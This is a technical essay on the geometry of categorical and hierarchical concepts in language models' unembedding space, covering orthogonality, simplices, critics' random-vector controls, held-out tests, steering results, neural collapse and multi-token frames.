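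- A value's vector is perpendicular to the step down to a subordinate value: $v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$.
- It is perpendicular to the difference between two subordinate values: $v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$.
- Differences at two levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular: $v_{\text{animal}} - v_{\text{plant}} \perp v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$.
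- Successive steps down are perpendicular: $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$.

Park and colleagues report that categories from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary, follow this pattern in two models. Critics reply that whitening and high dimensionality can produce right angles on their own.

The lengths depend on the choice of inner product, and requiring perpendicularity does not determine it. Suppose we double the first and fourth coordinates of the five tokens and halve those of the activations. The logits do not change, and the relations in Theorem 8 that apply to these tokens still hold. But $b_{\text{mammal}}$ is now 2, and the vector for "mammal", converted back to the original coordinates, becomes $4e_1$. The steering vector from mammal to bird changes from $e_2 - e_1$ to $e_2 - 4e_1$, so the difference subspace tilts. Both steering vectors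 satisfy the definition. Whitening selects one of the possible inner products by convention.

### Why the values form a simplex

By Proposition 9, the vectors are the corners of a $(k-1)$-dimensional simplex if the $k$ values are mutually exclusive and the model can produce any probability distribution over them.

Steering along a single line cannot favour each of three values separately, as the earlier example of mammal, bird and fish showed. A model that can produce any distribution must be able to favour each one, so Park and colleagues conclude that the three vectors form a triangle. They extend the argument to more values by induction.

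Park and colleagues meant the assumption about distributions to distinguish natural concepts from arbitrary lists such as {dog, sandwich, running}, but the simplex follows from Theorem 4 without it. Suppose $c_1 v_{\text{mammal}} + c_2 v_{\text{bird}} + c_3 v_{\text{fish}} = 0$. Taking the dot product with the token "dog" removes the bird and fish terms and leaves $c_1 b_{\text{mammal}}^2 = 0$, so $c_1 = 0$. Repeating this with "robin" and "trout" gives $c_2 = c_3 = 0$. The three vectors are therefore linearly independent, and linearly independent vectors are the corners of a simplex.

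The same proof works for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", provided that each has an exact vector, so forming a simplex is not evidence that a category is natural. The simplex also need not be regular, since the lengths and angles can vary.

### Projecting tokens onto the difference subspace

Corollary 10 describes what remains of a token after projection onto the span of the differences. Choose one value, $w_0$, as the baseline and put the differences from it into the columns of a matrix:

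$$L = \big[\,v_{w_1}-v_{w_0},\ \dots,\ v_{w_{k-1}}-v_{w_0}\,\big], \qquad \Pi = L\,(L^\top L)^{\dagger}L^\top.$$

$\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the difference subspace, and the dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if the columns are linearly independent. The corollary is that all tokens with the same value have the same projection, and that tokens with none of the values project to zero.

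This follows from Theorem 4 because the projection depends on a token only through $L^\top g(y)$, the list of the token's dot products with the differences. For a token with the value $w_i$, where $i \ge 1$, the list contains $b_{w_i}^2$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For a token with the baseline value, every entry is $-b_{w_0}^2$. For a token with none of the values, every entry is zero.

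With mammal as the baseline, the columns of $L$ in the example are $e_2 - e_1$ and $e_3 - e_1$. The dot products of "dog" with them are −1 and −1. The matrix $L^\top L$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and multiplying $(-1,-1)$ by its inverse gives $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$. The projection of "dog" is therefore

$$-\tfrac13(e_2-e_1)-\tfrac13(e_3-e_1) = \left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,0\right).$$

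"Cat" has the same dot products and so the same projection. The projection removes the fourth coordinate, which distinguished the two. The result also equals $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$, so the projection has removed the part that all animals share, as it did with the class means.

"Table" projects to zero, the centre of the triangle formed by the animals. In the general case, tokens outside the category also project inside the simplex, though not always to its centre.

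### Steering from mammal to bird

Now let all five tokens start with a logit of 0, so each has a probability of 0.20. Adding $v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}} = e_2 - e_1$ to the activation has the following effect.

| Token | Projection | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0) | −1 | 0.07 |
| cat | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0) | −1 | 0.07 |
| robin | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
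| trout | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0 | 0.18 |
| table | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.18 |

The odds of "robin" over "dog" rise from 1 to $e^2$, about 7.4, while the odds of "dog" over "cat" stay at 1. Any other vector in the difference subspace would also leave the odds of "dog" over "cat" unchanged, because the two tokens have the same projection onto that subspace.

But the total probability of the four animals also rises, from 0.80 to about 0.82, although the steering vector was meant only to exchange one kind of animal for another.

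This does not violate the definition, which covers only subordinate and causally separable concepts. The feature "is an animal" is neither. It is above the contrast between mammal and bird in the hierarchy, and the two cannot vary freely because every bird is an animal. The orthogonality in Theorem 8 does not rule this out either. Steering along $v_{\text{animal}}$ leaves the odds between mammals and birds unchanged, but steering from mammal to bird can still change the total probability of animals.

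The size and even the sign of the change depend on the text. Suppose "robin" starts with a logit of −5 while the other tokens stay at 0. The same steering vector now lowers the total for animals from 0.75 to 0.64, because the mammals lose more probability than the unlikely "robin" gains. Adding a multiple of $v_{\text{animal}}$ as well would restore the total, but the multiple would have to be about −0.32 in the first case and 1.62 in the second.

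A stricter definition that also kept the parent's probability fixed would exclude every useful vector. If an activation puts nearly all the probability on "dog" and "table", a steering vector must have the same dot product with both tokens to keep the total probability of animals constant. An activation that favours "robin" and "table" likewise requires equal dot products with those two tokens. The vector would then have the same dot product with "dog" and "robin", so it could not change the odds between them.

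### Do the premises hold?

The theory assumes that exact linear representations exist, but in a real model they almost certainly don't. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. Theorem 4 requires a vector's dot product to be equal across all tokens with a value and equal across all tokens without it, which gives almost 256,000 equations for the vector's 2,048 coordinates. Unless the tokens have a very special arrangement, only the zero vector solves them all. Park and colleagues accept that training is unlikely to produce exact representations, and expect the dot products to scatter around $b_w$ for tokens with the value and around zero for the rest, with a spread that is small compared with $b_w$.

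Even a small spread in the dot products can matter if the steering is strong. Suppose the dot product with the mammal vector is 1.1 for "dog" and 0.9 for "cat". Adding the vector once multiplies the odds of "dog" over "cat" by 1.2, which is tolerable. Adding ten times the vector multiplies them by 7.4.

Approximate versions of the predicted geometry may also arise from how often words appear near one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from these co-occurrence statistics. It predicts that in word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, the leading principal components separate broad categories before narrower ones. The paper finds the same pattern in large language models and concludes that the geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal directions. If so, finding such geometry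 in a model is only weak evidence for the premise of Theorem 4.

The theory also requires each token to have one fixed value for a given concept. Park, Choe and Veitch assume, for example, that the output "king" is enough to tell that the gender is male. But "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and it has the same unembedding vector in both senses. If "crane" counts as a bird, steering towards birds must raise its logit exactly as much as that of "robin", even in a text about a building site. Tokens that also form parts of other words cause a similar problem. The French words "bas" and "est" appear inside "basalt" and "estuary", and Park et al. say such overlaps add a lot of noise to their results.

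The assumption that the model can reach any distribution over the values matters less, because the simplex does not depend on it. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the model can only approach distributions that rule out a value. If exact vectors exist, adding the right combination of them to an activation can approach any distribution, though actual text may not produce such an activation. The number of dimensions is a firmer limit, because the vectors for exclusive values are linearly independent. A concept in Gemma-2B can therefore have at most 2,048 values with exact vectors.

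Finally, the proofs cover only the last layer. Whitening the unembedding vectors provides no inner product for earlier layers, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers as an open problem. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) instead fits a linear map from an item's representation at an earlier layer to its parent category's representation at a later one. This method also handles names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", whose parent category is "baseball player".

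### Words made of several tokens

Many words have no unembedding vector of their own. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so Park, Choe and Veitch could not use the pair "prince" and "princess". The problem goes deeper than missing data. The probability of "princess" is the probability of "prin" times the probability of "cess" after "prin", and the second factor comes from a different activation. The odds of "princess" over "queen" are therefore

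$$\exp\big(h(x)\cdot(u_{\text{prin}}-u_{\text{queen}})\big)\times P(\text{cess}\mid x,\text{prin}).$$

The last factor still contains a softmax denominator, so a single dot product no longer determines the odds, and the proof of Theorem 4 fails at its first step.

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) try to extend the linear picture to words that span several tokens. They found that for most models, fewer than 1% of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary database, are single tokens. The entries include rare words and long expressions, so this figure overstates the problem for everyday English.

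They represent a word as a frame, which is an ordered list of linearly independent vectors, one per token. The order matters because the tokens "ad" and "mit" form the English word "admit", while "mit" and "ad" form the Spanish "mitad", meaning "half". To compare a word with token vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and a word with token vectors $b_1,\dots,b_n$, all scaled to unit length, they match the tokens by position and use the whitened inner product:

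$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\sum_{j=1}^{\min(m,n)} a_j^\top M\, b_j, \qquad M = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}.$$

If "vegetarian" has two tokens and "vegetarianism" has the same two plus "ism", their correlation is $2/\sqrt6$, or about 0.82. "Admit" and "mitad" share both tokens, but in different positions, so they are only as correlated as "ad" and "mit".

A concept is then the frame with the smallest total squared distance to the words that express it. Valois and colleagues also subtract one concept from another, for example "man" from "woman", and take the frame nearest to the result.

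Their first piece of evidence is that the token vectors are linearly independent for over 99% of words in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. This would be expected anyway, since a few different vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always independent. A more informative result is that words had positive projections onto the frames of their own concepts, while random frames had projections near zero. However, each concept's frame is an average of the words that express it, which by itself raises these projections.

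Valois and colleagues also used the frames to guide text generation. At each step, their method takes the model's $k$ most likely next tokens and chooses the one whose resulting activations correlate best with the target concept. After "I like", for example, the concept "vegetarian" would favour "fruits" over "beef" and "football". In tests on Llama 3.1 70B with the concept "woman" minus "man", unguided text drifted towards the "man" side, and guidance counteracted the drift more strongly as $k$ grew. High values of $k$ can make the text incoherent. The effect of guidance was measured systematically only for this concept.

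The method chooses among the model's own candidates, so it does not test whether adding a frame to the activations would change the probability of one concept without changing the others. Valois and colleagues also extend the link between concepts and probabilities beyond single tokens by treating the correlation with a frame as a logit. They do not derive this link from the probabilities of successive tokens, so their framework has no counterpart to Theorem 4 for multi-token words.

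## Whether real models show this geometry, and whether random categories do too

Park and colleagues found the predicted right angles and simplices in Gemma-2B. Critics then found the same shapes in lists of unrelated words, and even in randomly generated unembedding vectors. The shapes alone are therefore weak evidence, and tests on words that weren't used to fit the vectors are more informative.

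### Fitting vectors to 957 categories

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of synonym sets. Each category's word list contains every word below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

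The vector for a category should give all of its words about the same projection and all other words a projection of about zero. The simplest candidate is the average of the category's whitened token vectors, but projections onto the average varied widely within a category. They therefore used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups. If $g_w$ is the whitened vector of a random word from category $w$, the estimate is

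$$v_w = \big(\tilde g_w\cdot \mathbb{E}[g_w]\big)\,\tilde g_w, \qquad \tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\big\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]\big\|}.$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance turns the vector away from directions in which the category's words vary most. For example, suppose the average is $(1,1)$ and the words have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. The estimate then points along $(1, 0.25)$. The estimate's length is the average projection of the category's words onto this direction, which corresponds to $b_w$ in the theory. Fifty words are too few to determine a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows, so the method shrinks the matrix towards a multiple of the identity.

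### Nonsense categories form simplices too

For their illustrations, Park and colleagues used separate lists of animals and plants, which they generated with GPT-4 and checked by hand. WordNet's own subdivisions of "animal" include unfamiliar ones such as "chordate". In two- and three-dimensional plots, the tokens for mammals, birds and fish gathered near the corners of a triangle perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

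The critics ran the same code on emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and on five meaningless categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. They also ran it on the animal lists with random vectors in place of Gemma's unembedding vectors. The same right angles and simplices appeared every time, and the critics concluded that whitening and high dimensionality produce them by default.

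They explained the right angles with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions. Suppose whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* "rubes". Among the bleggs, call *a* a "lant", *b* a "nant" and *c* a "blip". If each category's vector is the average of its members, then

$$\text{blegg} = (\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0),\qquad \text{rube} = (0,0,0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13),\qquad \text{lant} = (1,0,0,0,0,0),$$

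and three of the four relations in Theorem 8 follow:

- $\text{blegg}\cdot(\text{lant}-\text{blegg}) = \tfrac29-\tfrac19-\tfrac19 = 0$
- $\text{blegg}\cdot(\text{lant}-\text{nant}) = \tfrac13-\tfrac13 = 0$
- $(\text{blegg}-\text{rube})\cdot(\text{lant}-\text{nant}) = \tfrac13-\tfrac13 = 0$

The critics themselves used the sum $a+b+c$ for "blegg", which makes the first product −2. The average fixes this, and it also has the length that Theorem 4 prescribes. Their point then stands, because any other way of sorting the six letters into nested groups would give the same right angles. (Subtracting the average token, as whitening does, leaves only five dimensions and gives each pair of tokens a cosine of −1/5. The three relations still hold.)

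Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But two random directions in $d$ dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.022 for Gemma, too small a deviation from a right angle to see on a plot.

Simplices are just as easy to come by, since the averages of a few unrelated lists are almost always linearly independent. The plots seem to show something stronger, because the tokens cluster at the corners. But this too happens automatically if a plot shows the same words that produced the vectors. To see why, treat the whitened tokens as random vectors with $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1, and average $N$ of them:

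1. The average has a squared length of about $d/N$.
2. Each of the $N$ words also has a dot product of about $d/N$ with the average, because the word itself makes up one $N$th of it.
3. Measured in units of the average's length, the $N$ words therefore project to about 1, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N/d}$.
4. All other words project to about 0, with the same standard deviation.

For 100 nonsense words in Gemma, that standard deviation is about 0.22. Three such lists would form distinct clusters at the corners of a triangle, with the rest of the vocabulary around the origin. In their animal plots, Park and colleagues fitted the vectors to all the words they displayed, so the objection applies fully to these plots.

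The size of the simplex may still carry some information. Averaging $N$ unrelated vectors gives a shorter vector as $N$ grows, but it doesn't shrink a component that all the words share. A reader repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and got simplices, but they were smaller than those for animals.

### Words left out of the fit

The calculation also suggests a better test, which is to hold some of a category's words out of the fit. If the category is meaningless, only the words used in the fit should project to 1, and the held-out words should project to 0 like the rest of the vocabulary.

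Park and colleagues fitted each WordNet vector to 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. For most categories, the held-out words projected to about 1 and random words to about 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out projections also fell to about 0. The results were similar for verb categories and for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B. Whitening and high dimensionality cannot explain the held-out projections near 1, because both remain after shuffling. In a real category, the held-out words share a component with the words used to fit the vector.

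The test may be easier than it looks because the lists treat "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" as separate entries. Unless the split keeps all forms of a word together, "dog" can end up in the fitting set and "dogs" in the test set, and their vectors are probably similar. This would raise the held-out projections of any list, even a meaningless one. The shuffled control would not reveal the problem, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between "dog" and "dogs". A stricter control would keep Gemma's real vectors, use meaningless lists, and hold out all forms of a word together.

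If sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" both contain a component for "animal", their vectors should have a clearly positive cosine. In Gemma, the cosines followed the WordNet hierarchy. After shuffling, siblings were nearly perpendicular. A parent and its child remained similar, but only because they share words. With random vectors, a child that has a quarter of its parent's words has a cosine of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with the parent.

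The critics had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and took the right angle in their plot as a sign that the method was flawed. One of the paper's authors replied that the plot did not use a vector for joy. When vectors for joy and sadness were fitted to the critics' own lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so those two were far from perpendicular.

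The theory predicts a positive cosine between the joy and sadness vectors. Both raise the probability of emotion words relative to words like "table", so they share a component, and the opposition between joy and sadness appears only in their difference. Steering from sadness to joy therefore requires adding "joy minus sadness". Subtracting the sadness vector alone would lower the probability of sadness words without favouring joy.

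### Right angles from nested lists

The same author accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the team added several in a new version. The main ones concern the claim that a parent category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. Park and colleagues computed the cosine between these two vectors for every category and found values close to zero.

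High dimensionality alone would not make the cosine between $c-p$ and $p$ close to zero. If the vectors for parent $p$ and child $c$ were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, then $(c-p)\cdot p$ would equal $-\|p\|^2$, and the cosine would be about −0.71. In line with this, the cosines were far from zero when the researchers replaced each parent with a random category.

Nested word lists, however, can produce it. With shuffled vectors, the cosines were again close to zero, for the same reason as in the blegg example. The average of a random list and the average of a sublist have a dot product of $d/N_w$, where $N_w$ is the number of words in the larger list. The squared length of the larger list's average is also $d/N_w$, so that average has zero dot product with the difference between the two averages, whatever the words mean.

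To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew an independent 70% sample of words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. Suppose the sample for "blegg" contains only *a* and *b*, so its vector is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0,0,0)$, while "blip" is still *c*. The dot product of "blegg" with "blip minus blegg" is then −½, and the cosine is −0.58. If all three bleggs also had a value of 3 in a seventh coordinate, the cosine would be only −0.13, because the average of *a* and *b* would still contain most of what *c* has in common with them.

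With independent samples, the shuffled vectors were no longer orthogonal, with cosines of around −0.2. The random-vector model predicts about −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. The cosines for the original vectors stayed close to zero, and Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

This answers the objection that nesting alone explains the result. But it is not fully independent of the held-out test, because both rely on the words of a category sharing a strong component. The result also depends on whitening. When the researchers only centred the unembedding vectors, the cosines were no longer close to zero.

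### What happens to the logits

The theory is about effects on the output, so Park and colleagues also tested steering. They scaled the vector for a parent contrast, such as plant to animal, to length 1 and added it to the final activation. They then computed how much the logit difference changed for every pair of tokens with one from each side of the contrast. They computed the same change for pairs from a child contrast, such as mammal to reptile, where the logit difference should stay the same. The table gives means and standard deviations over all pairs.

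| Parent contrast | Change | Child contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. But these vectors were computed without holding out any words, so random lists would also show an effect. Under the random-vector model, two lists with $N_0$ and $N_1$ words give an average change of up to $\sqrt{d/N_0+d/N_1}$. This bound is 6.4 for lists of 100 words and 9.0 for lists of 50, the shortest allowed. The plant–animal result is therefore hard to interpret without the list lengths. The other two parent contrasts exceed 9.0, so they probably reflect real structure.

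The near-zero averages for the child contrasts are weaker evidence, since nested random lists would also produce them. The standard deviations are a harder test, because Theorem 4 requires the odds to stay the same for every pair, and they did not. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds of a particular reptile over a particular mammal typically rise or fall by a factor of about 3.4. Adding any vector of length 1 in the whitened space changes the logit differences of random token pairs by amounts with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Steering from plant to animal barely changes the average log odds between mammals and reptiles, but it changes the odds between individual words almost as much as a random vector of that length would.

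### Neural collapse

Research on image classifiers provides a separate reason to expect simplices. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern they called neural collapse. They kept training classifiers that already labelled every training image correctly. In the last layer, the activations of each class drew together around the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, so they came close to forming the corners of a regular simplex.

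The angle follows from the $k$ centred means adding up to zero. If each has length 1 and each pair has cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $k + k(k-1)c = 0$, so $c = -1/(k-1)$. This gives 120° for three classes and about 109° for four. No other arrangement makes the smallest angle between classes as large, which is a reason to expect it from training that rewards separating all classes equally. The prediction is more specific than Proposition 9, which allows simplices of any proportions.

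A language model, however, trains on next tokens, not animal classes. A regular simplex with a corner for every token in Gemma's vocabulary would need almost 256,000 dimensions. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) points to later work by Zhao, Thrampoulidis and others that adapts the idea by treating next-token prediction as classification with soft labels. Each text has a probability distribution over possible next tokens instead of one correct answer, and the resulting geometry is similar. Training this way could create category structure without category labels, since texts where the next word should be a mammal tend to allow many of the same tokens.

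A regular simplex can arise by chance, so neural collapse does not make a simplex better evidence for the theory. Perpendicular vectors of equal length also form a regular simplex. For example, subtracting the average of the lant, nant and blip vectors from each one gives every pair a cosine of −1/2, as neural collapse predicts for three classes. Tight clustering within each class would be stronger evidence, but a language model can cluster words only so tightly, because it still has to distinguish "dog" from "cat". At most, the words in a category could cluster tightly within the concept subspace while remaining distinct outside it.

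### Hierarchies in the middle layers

All of this evidence comes from the unembedding vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* looks at intermediate layers in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It covers five domains: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each model, the researchers kept only the facts it answered correctly.

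For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they fitted a separate linear map from members to parents, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan". They computed each map from the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples. The inverse of the map turns any parent's activation into a direction that its members should share, so they could test parts of the hierarchy not used in the fit. In the location domain, for instance, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

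To decode, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the member's activation. To steer, they subtracted the true parent's direction from the activation, added another parent's, and counted a success if the other parent became more probable than the true one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares the linear map with simple averages of the members' activations.

| Domain | Decoding, averages | Decoding, linear map | Steering, averages | Steering, linear map |
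|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The gap in steering makes sense because derivatives measure what changes the model's later activations, while averages only describe where the members lie. These figures come from multiple-choice prompts, and the results depend on the prompt. With plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of", steering with averages succeeded in 24% to 72% of cases, and steering with the linear map in 57% to 92%. Success also varied between models. Under the multiple-choice prompts, Qwen3 14B reached an accuracy of 0.76 on organisms, but steering worked only 12% of the time. In that model, the information was available in linear form, but the directions that revealed it had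 little influence on the answer.

Directions from a map fitted to one domain often decoded parents in another fairly well, but steering with them was again much less successful, and for some pairs of domains it almost never worked. The researchers conclude that the subspaces that affect the output are specific to each domain.

Scores were highest when the map had a rank of about 150 to 250, in models with 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. The map has to handle all the parents at its level, so its rank is not the dimension of a single categorical concept. The difference subspace for five continents, for example, would have at most four dimensions.

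The study also reports that hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. It uses persistent homology, a method that records how clusters and loops in a set of points appear and disappear as one connects points at increasing distances. The distance between the records of two hierarchical domains was typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this gap may come from processing, because the points for the hierarchies were averaged directions of length 1, while those for the nouns came directly from the model's activations. A control with randomly assigned parents, processed in the same way as the hierarchies, would show how much of the gap is due to processing. The study does not test whether the values of a concept form a simplex or whether parent and child directions are perpendicular, so the evidence for those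 predictions still comes from the last layer.

### The same word in different contexts

A word's unembedding vector is fixed, but its activation changes with the surrounding text. Hu and colleagues measured this change in 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept:", and in five others that drew attention to properties such as the word's category or sensory qualities. For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral sentence from the activation in each of the others.

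In the four models for which the spread is reported, a word's movement typically differed from the average direction by about 38° to 50°. More abstract words deviated more from the average (the correlation between concreteness and deviation was −0.21 to −0.41). Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less.

The pattern was similar across models. To predict how a word would move in Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues averaged the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved like it in Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions correlated with the real movements even after the researchers subtracted the average movement, while predictions with shuffled weights did not. The similarities between words in one model also matched those in the other models much more closely than those in word2vec or GloVe, a similar early method. So the shared structure goes beyond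 what these simpler models capture from word co-occurrence.

Unrelated directions in such a space would be about 90° apart, so angles of 38° to 50° mean that the words share much of their movement. Subtracting one class mean from another cancels this shared part. It cancels the part specific to each word only if that part averages to the same vector in both classes, for example mammals and birds. Otherwise, the difference between the two means changes with the context, and a subspace fitted in one kind of sentence will fit less well in another. Hu and colleagues did not group their words into mutually exclusive categories, so we can't tell from their results how large this effect is.

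## How projections relate to logits and probes

As the example of "king" and "queen" showed, the odds between two possible next tokens depend only on the dot product of the final activation with the difference between their unembedding vectors. In logarithms,

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)} = h\cdot(u_a-u_b).$$

As *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, the vector $u_a-u_b$ is the same for every text. Only the activation changes.

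Suppose a text asks whether a penguin is a mammal, a bird or a fish, and each answer is one token. Let the unembedding vectors be $(2,0,1)$ for "mammal", $(0,2,1)$ for "bird" and $(0,0,1)$ for "fish", and let $h=(0.5,1.5,3)$. The logits are 4, 6 and 3, which give probabilities of about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04 among these three answers. Subtracting the "fish" vector from the other two gives $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$, so the odds among the answers depend only on the first two coordinates of $h$. The third coordinate adds 3 to all three logits, so changing it can make the three answers more or less likely relative to other words but cannot change the odds among them.

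In general, $k$ single-token answers have $k-1$ log-odds against one of them chosen as the baseline. These depend only on the orthogonal projection of $h$ onto the span of the unembedding differences, because the rest of $h$ has a dot product of zero with each difference. The span has at most $k-1$ dimensions.

Any part of the activation that is perpendicular to all the differences between the unembedding vectors has no effect on the odds. A projection that discards only such vectors therefore preserves the odds, whether it is orthogonal or oblique.

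Most models normalize the activation before the unembedding step, dividing it by its overall size, and the formula holds for the normalized activation. Before normalization, the size of the log-odds also depends on the length of the whole activation. Some models also limit the size of each logit, which makes the odds depend on the part that all answers share. For example, if the model replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, logits of 6 and 3 still differ by 2.9, but logits of 26 and 23 differ by only 1.6. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) had to handle this exception separately for Gemma 4 in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*.

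A subspace can determine which of the likely answers a model chooses even if it barely affects the logits overall. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely and a small change in the difference between their logits can reverse the choice. In ten language models, Xu took the 5% of directions along which a change in the activation moves the logits least, and replaced the activation's component along them with its average. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The leading candidates differ along these directions, although most of the vocabulary does not. In individual texts, however, the total change in probabilities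 exceeded that of random changes only 47% to 68% of the time. A researcher who keeps only the directions that move the logits most overall could discard the ones that separate a particular set of answers.

### When many tokens share a value

The probability of the category "mammal" is the sum of the probabilities of "dog", "cat" and every other mammal token. The logarithm of this sum does not split into a sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so the log-odds between two categories are generally not linear in the activation.

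Take three of the tokens from the earlier steering example: "dog" at $(1,0,0,1)$, "cat" at $(1,0,0,-1)$ and "robin" at $(0,1,0,0)$. If these are the only mammals and birds, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mammal})}{P(\text{bird})} = h_1-h_2+\log\left(e^{h_4}+e^{-h_4}\right).$$

The odds of a mammal over a bird are 2 when $h=(0,0,0,0)$ and about 20 when $h=(0,0,0,3)$. The fourth coordinate distinguishes "dog" from "cat" and lies outside the difference subspace for animal class, but it still changes these odds because a strong preference for one mammal raises the total probability of mammals.

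A small change in the activation shifts the log-odds between mammals and birds in proportion to that change's dot product with the mammals' average unembedding vector minus the birds'. Each average weights every animal by its current share of its category's total probability. In a text about pets, "dog" and "cat" dominate the mammal average, and in a text about the sea, "whale" and "dolphin" do. The difference between the averages therefore varies from text to text, and over many texts it can span far more than $k-1$ dimensions.

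If the exact vectors of Theorem 4 exist, steering with them changes all logits within a category equally. Adding $v_{\text{bird}}-v_{\text{mammal}}$ therefore changes the log-odds between the two categories by the same amount in every text. Coordinates outside the difference subspace affect the log-odds before steering, but not the size of this change.

### Different weights with the same probabilities

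Adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding vector adds $c\cdot h$ to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A model's probabilities therefore determine only the differences between its unembedding vectors. Kadav and colleagues confirmed this on the output layers of real models and used it for compression. Rounding unembedding vectors to four bits distorts the predictions, but it distorts them less for some sets of vectors than for others that give the same probabilities before rounding. In XGLM-1.7B, subtracting the average unembedding vector before the simplest kind of rounding reduced the distortion by 93%.

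A probe with $k$ classes has the same freedom. It gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot a+b_i$, where $a$ is the activation, and usually applies softmax to the scores. The earlier probe for three values on a line gave a point at $t$ the scores $-2t-1$ for mammal, 0 for bird and $2t-1$ for fish. Adding $2t$ to each score gives $-1$, $2t$ and $4t-1$. This changes the weight for mammal from $-2$ to 0 but leaves every probability the same, so a weight of 0 here doesn't mean that the activation has no bearing on whether the animal is a mammal.

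*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) combined such shifts with invertible changes of coordinates. Across 100 random combinations for a ten-class readout, no probability changed by more than about $3\times10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

Requiring the weight vectors to sum to zero removes the ambiguity. Training with a penalty on squared weights does this automatically, because the centred weights have the smallest total squared length of all equivalent sets. Each centred weight vector is an average of differences between weight vectors, so it lies in the span of those differences. The number of dimensions a readout uses is therefore the rank of its centred weight matrix, which is at most $k-1$ for $k$ classes. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) counts dimensions this way.

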